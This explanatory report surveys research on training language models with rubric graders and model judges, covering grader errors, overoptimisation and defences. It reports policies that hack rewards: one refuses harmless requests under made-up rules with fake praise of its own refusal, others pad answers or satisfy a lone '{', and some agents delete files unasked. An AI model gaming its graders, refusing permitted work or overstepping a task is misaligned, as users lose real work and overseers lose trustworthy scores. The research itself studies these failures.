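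A panel of three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same responses against the same rubrics. The panel had no influence on training. Before the training runs, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%.

Because the panel is not a substitute for doctors, Mahmoud and colleagues also compared all the graders' judgments with those of medical experts on other responses. They used macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives equal weight to passes and failures. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2, within the panel members' range of 79.7 to 80.9. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3, only about four points lower.

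Those four points made a large difference in training. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the grader credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier. They then calculated how many of these new credits were wrong:

exploitation rate = weight of the new credits that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all new credits

If the grader newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 39 of them, the rate is 39%. The results were:

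| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two thirds of the policy's apparent improvement was false. This rate is conservative in that a credit counts as wrong only if every panel member rejects it. But it may overstate deliberate-looking exploitation, because a grader that wavers at random also produces new credits that are wrong, and these make up a larger share once real improvement slows down.

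The HealthBench results suggest that the policy trained with the weak grader did get worse late in training. Mahmoud and colleagues tested on 1,000 conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The original model scored 21.4%. Training with the weak grader raised the score to a peak of 29.3% after 200 steps, but it fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. Training with the strong grader raised it to 31.9% at step 350, and it was still 31.6% at the end. Larger policies also exploited the weak grader. In medical runs with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

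Running a panel of three leading models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a cheaper warning sign. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as training succeeds, because the policy learns to write as though it could see the rubric. The gap closely tracked the panel's scores in every run (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and reached its best value within 100 steps of when the panel's scores did. The weak grader's own scores kept rising until the end of training, or nearly so, and so couldn't be used to decide when to stop.

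### Three kinds of grader error

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 wrong credits, and a smaller model sorted the explanations. Three kinds of error covered them, which the bicarbonate question can illustrate:

- Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%). The criterion asks for the calculation and the safer dose, and the grader accepts the calculation alone.
- Credit for something implied (34.6%). The response recommends a small first dose without giving a reason, and the grader assumes that the reason was the risk of overcorrection.
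- Loose matching (29.4%). The response warns about side effects in general, and the grader accepts this in place of the specific risk.

The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type of error were nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come more from rubric grading itself than from either model. The proportions could also partly reflect how GPT-5.4 describes errors, since it explained all of them.

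All three errors reward a response for resembling a good answer, and a policy can learn to produce that resemblance on any question. The errors can therefore stop or reverse progress, as consistent test errors can in software repair. Rubric writers can reduce the first error by splitting compound criteria. The other two depend more on how strictly the grader reads.

### What the rubric leaves out

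Even a grader that applied every criterion perfectly would miss a false statement that no criterion covers. A response could give the correct bicarbonate dose, meet the whole rubric and then invent a drug interaction without losing points.

To look for such gaps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong grader and compared its answers with those of the original model on 500 questions. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. When the same three models judged without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubrics, from 1 to 7, were:

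| Quality | Original model | After training with the strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

With the stronger grader, the overall decline was less than half as large as with the weak one, but the trained model was better only at completeness. This is probably because about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% to things it should avoid, such as errors. After training, responses met 42.5% of the first kind of criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second, down slightly from 51.6%. The average response grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

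*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a rubric from the same collection that shows how this happens. The question is at what age children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation, and the core of the answer is between one and four years. The rubric has 16 criteria. One requires two technical names for the condition to appear at least twice each, another requires a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit", and a third requires a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors. Brevity also counts toward the score, but a response can gain more points by adding material than it loses by being long.

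Longer answers also contained more mistakes. Among responses to the same question, those that met more of the content criteria made more incorrect claims, although the proportion of incorrect claims hardly changed. The number of wrong statements may matter more to a patient than the proportion. Mahmoud and colleagues present these links as correlations. To establish the cause, they would have to change the balance of criteria in a rubric and train again.

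The judges' preference for the original model also calls for some caution. Their instructions asked them to rate conciseness and to mark a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medicine, but it accounts for part of the preference. No physicians compared the two sets of answers, and judges without rubrics have biases, which the next section discusses.

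The effect was smaller on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. The likely reason seems to be that the answers also grew less, to about 3,400 characters. The smaller decline can't be due to HealthBench's rubrics, which are better balanced, with 22.5% of their weight on things to avoid, because the policy had trained on RubricHub in both cases and the judges saw no rubric. Three quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics still rewards content. HTN reports OpenAI's finding that language models already write better responses than experts to the benchmark's examples, and some of that advantage could come from models writing longer answers than busy doctors do.

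### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues (August 2026) proposed a defence against grader errors. At each training step, the system removes a random 30–50% of the criteria from the reward but keeps at least three. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the reward only some of the time. All 16 rollouts for a question use the same subset, because otherwise one response could score higher than another just because its criteria were easier. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

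To see why this might work, suppose two responses each lead their group by 3 points, one entirely on a single criterion and the other by 1 point on each of three. If the system drops each criterion half the time, both keep an average lead of 1.5 points, but the first response loses its entire lead half the time and the second only one time in eight. Updates that favour the first response are therefore noisier, which should make the model slower to learn tricks that depend on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition and have not established it.

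They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on RubricHub, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the results. The medical test was the hard part of HealthBench and the science test was ResearchQA, a set of research questions. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same test answers climbed to 72%. The table gives the average scores between steps 400 and 600, after the decline had begun:

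| Subject and model size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but hardly changed each model's best score. The 8-billion-parameter medical models peaked at 31.2% without dropout, 30.9% with 30% dropout and 31.5% with 50% dropout. A developer who stopped training at the peak would do about as well without dropout. Dropout is most useful when nobody can tell where the peak is. A stronger judge that grades occasional samples could often show this, as could the warning sign from Mahmoud and colleagues, which needs fewer resources.

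The medical gains are also uncertain. When Yang and colleagues repeated the 4-billion-parameter run with 50% dropout, the model scored 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The two dropout runs had the same setup, but their scores differ by 3.1 points, which is more than the gain at 8 billion parameters. The science gains are larger at that size, but each comes from a single run.

A refinement drops similar criteria together, so that a near-copy of a dropped criterion can't keep rewarding the same trick. Yang and colleagues report that this beat ordinary dropout in both subjects at every model size. For the 4-billion-parameter medical model, however, their reported lead of 2.8 points comes from only the later run of each method. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout was ahead by 1.1 points.

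Neither version makes up for criteria or penalties missing from the rubric, because dropout can only sample from those that exist.

### Changing the rubric during training

A more direct fix for missing criteria is to add them when the policy starts to exploit their absence. Mahmoud and colleagues cite an earlier argument that rubrics written before training miss failures that appear only as the policy changes. They suggest updating rubrics during training, reweighting the criteria and adding specific penalties as next steps, but tested none of these.

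Updating the rubric should be compatible with GRPO as long as all the responses in a group are graded against the same version. Noticing what the rubric is missing is harder. In the medical runs, the loss of accuracy did not show up in the rubric scores. Only judges working without the rubric found it, and a physician might have found other problems. A model that updates the rubric by looking for useful content in better answers could also worsen the imbalance by adding still more things to include.

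Changing only the criteria's weights may not be enough. Yang and colleagues tested POW3R, a method that keeps the criteria but gives more weight to those on which a group's responses differ. With POW3R, the medical model's late score was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% with the unchanged rubric. They suspect that POW3R put more pressure on the criteria that the policy was already learning to exploit. But they simplified the method and ran it only once, so the result is weak evidence against reweighting and is barely relevant to adding new criteria.

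### Rewriting the question

*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues at Amazon, June 2026) attributes some bad rubrics to the questions they are written for. A broad question has so many good answers that a rubric can't list what they should contain, so its criteria become vague. Carelessly narrowing the question can be just as bad.

One example starts with a user who asks what testosterone level is safe in men. A simple rewrite changed the question to one about the upper limit in a particular medical guideline, which the user had never mentioned. The rubric then required the exact figure and the name of the guideline. All four sample responses received the same verdict on each of the six criteria, so the policy could not have learned anything from the rubric.

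QUBRIC narrows the question in several steps:

1. Several strong models answer the original question, and the system extracts the key points from their answers.
2. A model picks one or two of these points and writes a realistic scenario in which they form the only correct core answer.
3. A model compares a strong answer with one from the policy and writes criteria for what the policy's answer lacks.
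4. The system keeps only questions with a pass rate between 20% and 50%.

The rewritten testosterone question describes a sports doctor who finds a level of 1,450 nanograms per decilitre in an Olympic powerlifter. This time, 10 of the 13 criteria were each met by some of the four responses but not by others. One criterion required the response to consider natural causes, and two of the four did.

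Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in this way. Its score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult general requests, rose from 71.0 to 76.5, while training with rubrics for the original questions lowered it to 68.6. Its average on three tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning rose from 56.4 to 62.7, compared with 58.1 for the original questions. The rewriting clearly mattered in these experiments, but the reasoning results come from single runs. None of the benchmarks is medical, so the testosterone question only illustrates the method.

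The method also favours criteria that contain the facts the judge needs. A judge can easily check whether a response "explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding", but needs its own knowledge to decide whether an explanation is scientifically accurate. Different judges agreed more on criteria that contain the facts (0.72 against 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), though the sample had only 59 criteria that don't. A criterion that penalises any false medical claim also requires the judge's own knowledge, so making a rubric easier to grade can make it worse at catching the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

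QUBRIC partly makes up for this with general criteria on safety, factual accuracy and formatting, which apply to every question and make up 30% of the reward. In tests with a shopping assistant, criteria written for each question made the answers more helpful but led the policy to repeat recommendations and invent product identifiers. Adding the general criteria largely fixed both problems, which is some evidence that explicit penalties can fill a gap in a rubric once someone has noticed it.

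In medicine, the rewriting has its own drawback, because a policy trained only on complete cases gets no practice in noticing what is missing. The original user gave no age, test result or reason for asking, and a good doctor might start by asking for them. The powerlifter question supplies these details in advance, but patients will go on asking vague questions.

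## Writing and general requests scored by a model judge

A rubric for a medical question can at least list facts that a good answer should contain, but a short story has no such list, and two good editors may prefer different drafts for sensible reasons. Many everyday requests are similar. In *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, Brown (2026) gives the example of an assistant handling a customer's refund, where it is hard to say what counts as doing this well.

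Developers often score responses to writing and general requests with a model judge that has general instructions but no rubric for the particular request. If the judge gives a high score to a story that an editor dislikes, the score may be wrong, or the editor's preference may be one of several reasonable ones. False positives and false negatives therefore have no exact meaning, and researchers who want to measure a judge's errors need a proxy for the correct score.

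### Scoring one response or comparing two

The simplest method shows the judge one response and asks for a score, for example from 0 to 9. Decent responses tend to get similar scores, and if all eight rollouts in a group get a 7, their advantages in GRPO are all zero. One remedy is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. A response with 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 then scores 7.4, and one with an even split scores 7.5. But GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so small differences that may be noise can affect the update as much as large ones. If half the rollouts score 7.4 and half 7.5, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0 and 9.

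The alternative is to show the judge two responses and ask which is better. The judge then doesn't need to score responses on a consistent scale. A response's reward can be the share of the other rollouts in its group that it beats, so one that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 0.71. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a legal benchmark in which rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.150 with the true quality ranking, compared with 0.908 for pairwise comparison. The drawback is the extra computation, since eight rollouts make 28 pairs to judge and sixteen make 120.

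Kimi K2, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, judged its own responses to general requests. According to Moonshot's technical report, the model wrote several responses to a request and then compared them in pairs, using general principles, criteria that people had written for particular kinds of request, and rules against reward hacking. One of these rules forbade opening with praise for the user, and another forbade explaining why the response was good.

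A policy can learn to exploit a judge that never changes, so Moonshot kept training the critic during reinforcement learning. It used the policy's latest rollouts on verifiable tasks, where the reward already showed which attempts were right, and expected the critic's better judgement to carry over to tasks without a checkable answer. This seems plausible for qualities such as sound reasoning, but it is less clear how training on mathematics answers would help a critic judge whether a story is moving.

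### Overoptimisation

The risk of training against an imperfect judge was clear before most current methods existed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people, because their experiments would have needed too many human labels. They had the gold model label pairs of responses, trained other reward models on those labels, and then trained policies against these imperfect copies. As the policies trained, the copies' scores kept rising, while the gold model's scores rose at first and then fell. They call this *overoptimisation*.

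*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives their formula for the gain in the gold score:

gain = d × (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The constants α and β depend on the size of the copied reward model and how much data it learned from. The gain peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero where log d = α/β, so the value of d at which the gain returns to zero is always about 2.7 times its value at the peak. For example, if α is 2 and β is 1, the gain peaks at 2.7 when d is 2.7 and returns to zero when d reaches 7.4.

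The same curve fitted methods that train directly on preference pairs, so leaving out the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. Developers could stop training near the peak, but as in the medical runs, the training score doesn't show where the peak is.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A better judge might push the peak further away or remove it. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), using a design based on that of Gao and colleagues. Their reference judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored responses to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

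Some of the smaller judges learned to give a score immediately. Others learned to reason first, by imitating the reference judge's written reasoning and then through reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = 1 − (judge's score − reference score)² ÷ 81

A judge whose score was off by three points received a reward of 0.89, and one whose output contained no valid score received −1. Training a judge this way is itself a verifiable task, because its score can be checked against the reference score.

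The researchers then used the judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, and had the reference judge score their responses to 1,000 requests held back from training. With judges that didn't reason, most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the reference judge fell. A larger judge delayed the decline and raised the peak score, but neither it nor a penalty for moving too far from the original model prevented the decline.

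Policies trained by reasoning judges also received close to the maximum score from those judges, but this time the reference judge's scores rose too, so the reasoning judges had succeeded by the experiment's standard. The rise was slow until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster.

### How the policies earned high scores

Liu and colleagues read the responses and found that the best-scoring policies had learned to get high scores from the judges without doing what the user asked. One policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, refused harmless requests, such as writing a short essay on good habits. It cited a made-up rule against the request and added text that looked like an independent assessment praising the refusal. It did this in all of the more than 100 responses the researchers inspected.

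The reference judge's instructions already included rules against such tricks, because the researchers had seen similar ones in early trials. They rewrote the instructions several times to target this behaviour, but the judge still did not detect it.

The behaviour also fooled a different judge. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a baseline model, the policy scored 89.6%, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a policy trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs scored 86.2% there and 90.8% on creative writing. This second policy did so partly by adding requirements to the user's request that its own response met, so that GPT-4.1 would mark down the other response for missing them. Training with pairwise comparisons took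 about six times as long and didn't remove the problem.

These results are evidence against the benchmark as well as the judges, because a reader who saw only the ranking would conclude that an 8-billion-parameter model that refuses to write is one of the best writers available. Policies trained from two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so the result also depends on the starting model.

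Brown is more optimistic about judges. In his experience, they are often good at spotting reward hacking afterwards if a person would recognise it in the same response. The refusals would be obvious to any reader, so this experiment is a counterexample, at least for a judge that scores responses. A separate judge that only looks for cheating might do better, particularly if it had examples of earlier tricks.

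### Why agreement on a test set was misleading

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge agreed with the reference judge on 738 examples. In the table, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after a peak |
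| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Fell after a peak |
| 8 billion, reasons, but did not imitate the reference judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell after a peak |
| 4 billion, reasons, imitated the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, reasons, imitated the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, and the one with the lowest led to high scores. This is probably mainly because the test examples were ordinary responses from existing models, while training favors responses that the judge wrongly scores highly. A trick that appears in one ordinary response in 100,000 would almost certainly be missing from 738 test examples. But 1,200 training steps of at least 1,024 rollouts each make more than 1.2 million rollouts. Even the untrained policy would be expected to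 produce the trick about 12 times in that many, and training then makes it more common.

Agreement also doesn't show whether two judges make the same mistakes. A small judge that had imitated the reference judge's reasoning may have copied its weaknesses, so a trick that worked on one would work on the other. This would explain why imitation mattered so much. It would also mean that the last two rows of the table show only that the reference judge could no longer detect the policy's tricks, not that judgement had improved. People reading the responses could still detect them, and a reference judge from a different family might have too.

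### Planting a bias in the judge

Real judges have many biases, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately added known biases. One judge scored responses from a small Qwen3 policy against rubrics. A second judge checked for one feature unrelated to quality, and the policy earned a bonus of 0.5 whenever that feature was present. The features were particular words, a blessing, a fixed format and praise for the response itself. The first judge's score is used as the measure of quality, though that judge presumably has its own biases.

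The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. The timing depended on how often the feature already appeared in good responses. The researchers measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which divides the odds that a successful response has the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. If 20% of successful responses and 10% of unsuccessful ones praise themselves, the ratio is (0.2 ÷ 0.8) ÷ (0.1 ÷ 0.9) = 2.25. In the runs on instruction following, the results were:

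| Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

This is likely because ordinary training makes a feature more common when it often accompanies good work, so the policy earns the bonus more often. The pattern is only suggestive because there were so few runs.

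Exploiting the bonus made the models worse. A policy trained on medical requests scored 47.4 on HealthBench without the bonus and 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise. Its WritingBench score fell from 4.1 to 3.3. But after training on instruction following, the policy with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5 on an Arena-Hard test, compared with 8.5 for the policy without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge gave higher scores to some of the same habits.

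They also built a detection agent, a language model that reads the requests, responses and scores in a training log and looks for the step at which exploitation began. In ordinary training, nobody knows which step that is. With planted biases, researchers do know, so they can test whether a detector finds the right step before relying on that detector in a run where quality is unknown.

### Predicting which weakness a policy will find

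Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict the exploited weakness before training. They reasoned that a policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes tries the trick and the judge sometimes accepts it. They combined the two in a measure called exposure:

exposure = rollouts per step × share of rollouts that use the trick × share of those the judge accepts

With 256 rollouts per step, a trick that appears in 2% of rollouts and works on the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. A trick that appears in 0.5% and works 90% of the time is rewarded about 1.2 times. The model should learn the first trick sooner, even though the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

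The researchers had their judges compare mathematics answers with an answer key instead of judging writing, so that a hidden rule-based checker could detect when a judge was wrong. The policy, a small Qwen model, rarely used any of the 14 tricks they studied, so the researchers planted the tricks by fine-tuning it on examples. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first trick to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs, and the trick that the policy used most often came first in only two. In six further runs, the researchers planted two tricks, one more common and the other more often successful, and exposure correctly predicted which trick would win in all six.

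This helps explain the earlier finding that training a small answer checker to be more accurate made it easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues found that training raised the checker's overall accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%, but also raised the share of problems on which it accepted a single "{" from 13% to 63%. On hard problems, policies exploited the trained checker in all three runs and the original in only one.

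Exploitation happened only on hard problems, which fits the extra weight GRPO gives to rare successes. On a hard problem, an accepted trick is often the only success in its group, and its advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on an easy problem. Developers who choose hard tasks because models learn the most from them may therefore also be giving tricks the most weight.

The method is hard to apply to writing. Measuring exposure requires a list of tricks to look for, but the made-up rules and self-assessments in the Meta and Yale study combined several tricks, and that combination took hundreds of steps to emerge. Exposure predicts only the first trick to take hold, and in several runs another one later replaced it. Tricks that weren't planted were so rare that their exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted them all, and no trick with an exposure below 1.92 took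 hold in the main runs. Policies without planted tricks showed no exploitation in 300 steps, but much longer runs could give rare tricks time to spread.

### Whether training carries over between kinds of task

If judges are so easy to exploit, developers might prefer to train on mathematics and hope that the model also gets better at general requests. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested this with a pretrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Every run used 5,000 prompts and the same training algorithm, and only the prompts and the reward changed. Chat responses, and mathematics solutions in some runs, got their scores from a reward model that had learned from human preferences and never saw the answer key. The results, in percent, were:

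| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer key | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Gains carried over between chat and mathematics in both directions, but not equally. Chat training improved MATH-500 scores almost as much as mathematics training did, and lagged only on the harder AIME problems. Mathematics training produced about 45% of the gain that chat training did on AlpacaEval 2 and about 71% on Arena-Hard. More verifiable data probably wouldn't close the gap, since another model trained on verifiable answers, with 46 times as many prompts from a wide range of subjects, reached only 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2.

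Yin and colleagues attribute most of the gains on MATH-500 to fewer reasoning errors rather than tidier answers. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of responses to 20.0% after chat training. But some Qwen models also improve at mathematics with random rewards, so chat training may be bringing out skills the model already had rather than teaching it new ones.

The chat scores need more caution because they come from a model judge. The policy trained on chat wrote longer responses, but it still led on Arena-Hard when the benchmark discounted length and formatting (77.0% compared with 62.8%). It was probably not just exploiting the judge, because it also improved at mathematics and code, which a policy that refused every request could not have done. The runs were also short, at about 61,000 rollouts, which is at most a twentieth of the number in the Meta and Yale experiment. The strategy found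 in that experiment didn't become common until more than halfway through training, so these results don't show what longer training against the same reward model would do.

### Mixing the two rewards

Yin and colleagues also trained on an even mix of mathematics and chat. When the answer key scored the mathematics and the reward model scored the chat, the policy reached 81.0% on MATH-500, 14.1% on AIME and 46.5% on AlpacaEval 2. When the reward model scored everything, it reached 78.6%, 12.9% and 54.0%. Using the answer key therefore raised the mathematics scores a little but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 7.5 points, while Arena-Hard hardly changed.

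Both mixtures did worse on the chat benchmarks than training on chat alone. The total number of prompts was fixed and the mixtures had only half as many chat prompts, so this doesn't show that verifiable rewards harm chat performance. In the same study, chat scores kept rising with more chat prompts, while 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gains in mathematics and code. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore do best with a fairly small share of verifiable tasks.

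Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta report a better result from mixing the two kinds of reward in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with an answer key and on real users' requests with a reward model. Training on both gave better average results than training on either alone, and even gave higher scores on general requests than training only on those. The amount of data may explain the difference from the Qwen result, since the combined run used 100,000 mathematics prompts and 50,000 general ones, while the main experiments on general requests used 1,000 prompts.

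The size of such gains also depends on which model judges the responses. One of Lanchantin and colleagues' policies, trained only on general requests, won 83.1% of its AlpacaEval comparisons when an older version of GPT-4 was the judge and 60.1% when GPT-4o was. The policy did much better than the untrained model under both judges, so it is more certain that the policy improved than by how much.

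Mixing verifiable and judged tasks can also help when the judged tasks have a rubric. Chen and colleagues cite *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which found that combining answer keys for closed scientific questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

In all these experiments, each response gets only one kind of score, so the verifiable tasks don't stop the policy from exploiting the judge on the others. Combining both scores on the same task offers more protection. Chen and colleagues' StitchCUDA system rewards code both for meeting a rubric and for running correctly, so code that only looks good gains nothing overall. For writing, a program can check a story's length or whether it includes a required phrase, but the judge still has to score the story's quality.

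## Office and professional work in environments built by experts

A program can check some parts of office work, such as whether a spreadsheet total is right, but someone has to judge others, such as whether the accompanying note would help a client. Training on this work also requires a simulated office, with files, emails and software that respond when the policy uses them. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces* summarises a report in The Atlantic about Cirrus Sleep, a pillow manufacturer that the data company Turing invented, with accounts, staff reviews and gossip. Another environment recreates a lawsuit against an assisted-living facility and contains more than 100 fictional documents.

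Companies hire former lawyers, bankers and consultants to help build these environments. One founder told Barber and Denain that creating good tasks depends more on knowing the field and prompting well than on machine-learning skills.

To see what that knowledge contributes, suppose an AI developer commissions a task about valuing a small company. A buyer values the company at eight times its yearly profit. An email then arrives saying that a customer who accounts for a fifth of sales is leaving. The policy has to update the spreadsheet and write the buyer a short note on what the company is now worth. The figures below are in millions of dollars:

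| | Before | Correct update | Update by someone who cuts every cost by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Materials | 4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Rent and salaries | 4 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Profit | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Value of the company | 16 | 6.4 | 12.8 |

When the company sells less, it needs less material, but its rent and salaries stay the same. An engineer who overlooked this could write an answer key with twice the correct value, and training would reward the mistake.

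### Choosing the work

People from a field can help engineers design spreadsheet exercises because they know which ones resemble paid work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose tasks for a benchmark of professional work. OpenAI picked nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then selected the occupations within them that had the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. Professionals from the resulting 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks.

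For *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) at Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers, first surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers about how they spend their time. Financial modelling took up the largest share of the bankers' core work, so a valuation task would be a sensible choice. But core work filled only 47% of the professionals' time. Much of the rest went on meetings, messages and administration, which are harder to turn into tasks with a clear result.

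### Building the office

Vidgen and colleagues had teams of experts act out whole projects. Each team spent five to ten days on the work, with one expert playing the customer and the others taking roles such as partner and analyst. The emails, spreadsheets and slides they produced became the environment. The benchmark has 33 of these "worlds", averaging 166 files each. The experts then wrote 480 tasks that use the files.

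A real project contains the clutter of office work, such as old drafts and changes of plan. Inc. Russia describes a task from the start-up Halluminate in which an agent had to edit a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and the minutes of four meetings. The terms of the deal had changed, so the agent had to find the latest instructions and leave the other clauses alone. Agents missed necessary edits, used the wrong method of analysis or relied on outdated information. According to Halluminate's *RL Environments for Financial Services*, practising deal professionals wrote and reviewed all 88 problems in this benchmark.

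The software also has to be realistic. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many builders have an AI model copy a website, and that the copies have too many bugs to be useful for training.

### Deciding what a good answer must contain

For each task, Vidgen and colleagues' experts wrote a rubric of one to ten criteria, about four on average. They included only things without which the work would be incomplete. For the valuation, an expert might require that:

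- The note gives a value of $6.4 million.
- The spreadsheet keeps rent and salaries at $4 million.
- The value in the spreadsheet still updates when someone changes the sales figure.

The expert would leave a market overview or a chart out of the rubric, because a busy buyer may not want either. This avoids one problem with the medical rubrics, which rewarded so much content that the policy's answers became long and less accurate. But a rubric of required items doesn't discourage harmful extra actions. In 36 of Vidgen and colleagues' 30,720 runs, the agent deleted files without being asked to. A deletion doesn't lower the agent's score unless it causes a required item to fail, though most managers would consider it worse than a badly rounded number.

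A grader can also be stricter than a competent professional. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) describes a customer-support benchmark in which a run passes only if the final database matches a reference. An agent that makes the right decision but records it with a nonstandard value fails. Someone who has done the job knows how serious such an error is, since in some companies a supervisor would correct the entry, while in others the wrong code might send a refund to the wrong account.

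Experts can also rate how bad a failure is. Patwardhan and colleagues asked them to do this for work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human professional's. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% were bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% that were catastrophic. The catastrophic category covered failures such as insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. A reward that recorded only wins and losses would give the same score to an insulting reply and a slightly thin report.

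### Checking that the task is possible

If the valuation spreadsheet had a single line for all costs, nobody could work out the new profit. The policy would either fail every attempt or earn its reward by guessing which costs were fixed. An accountant would probably notice the missing information, because they would ask for it first.

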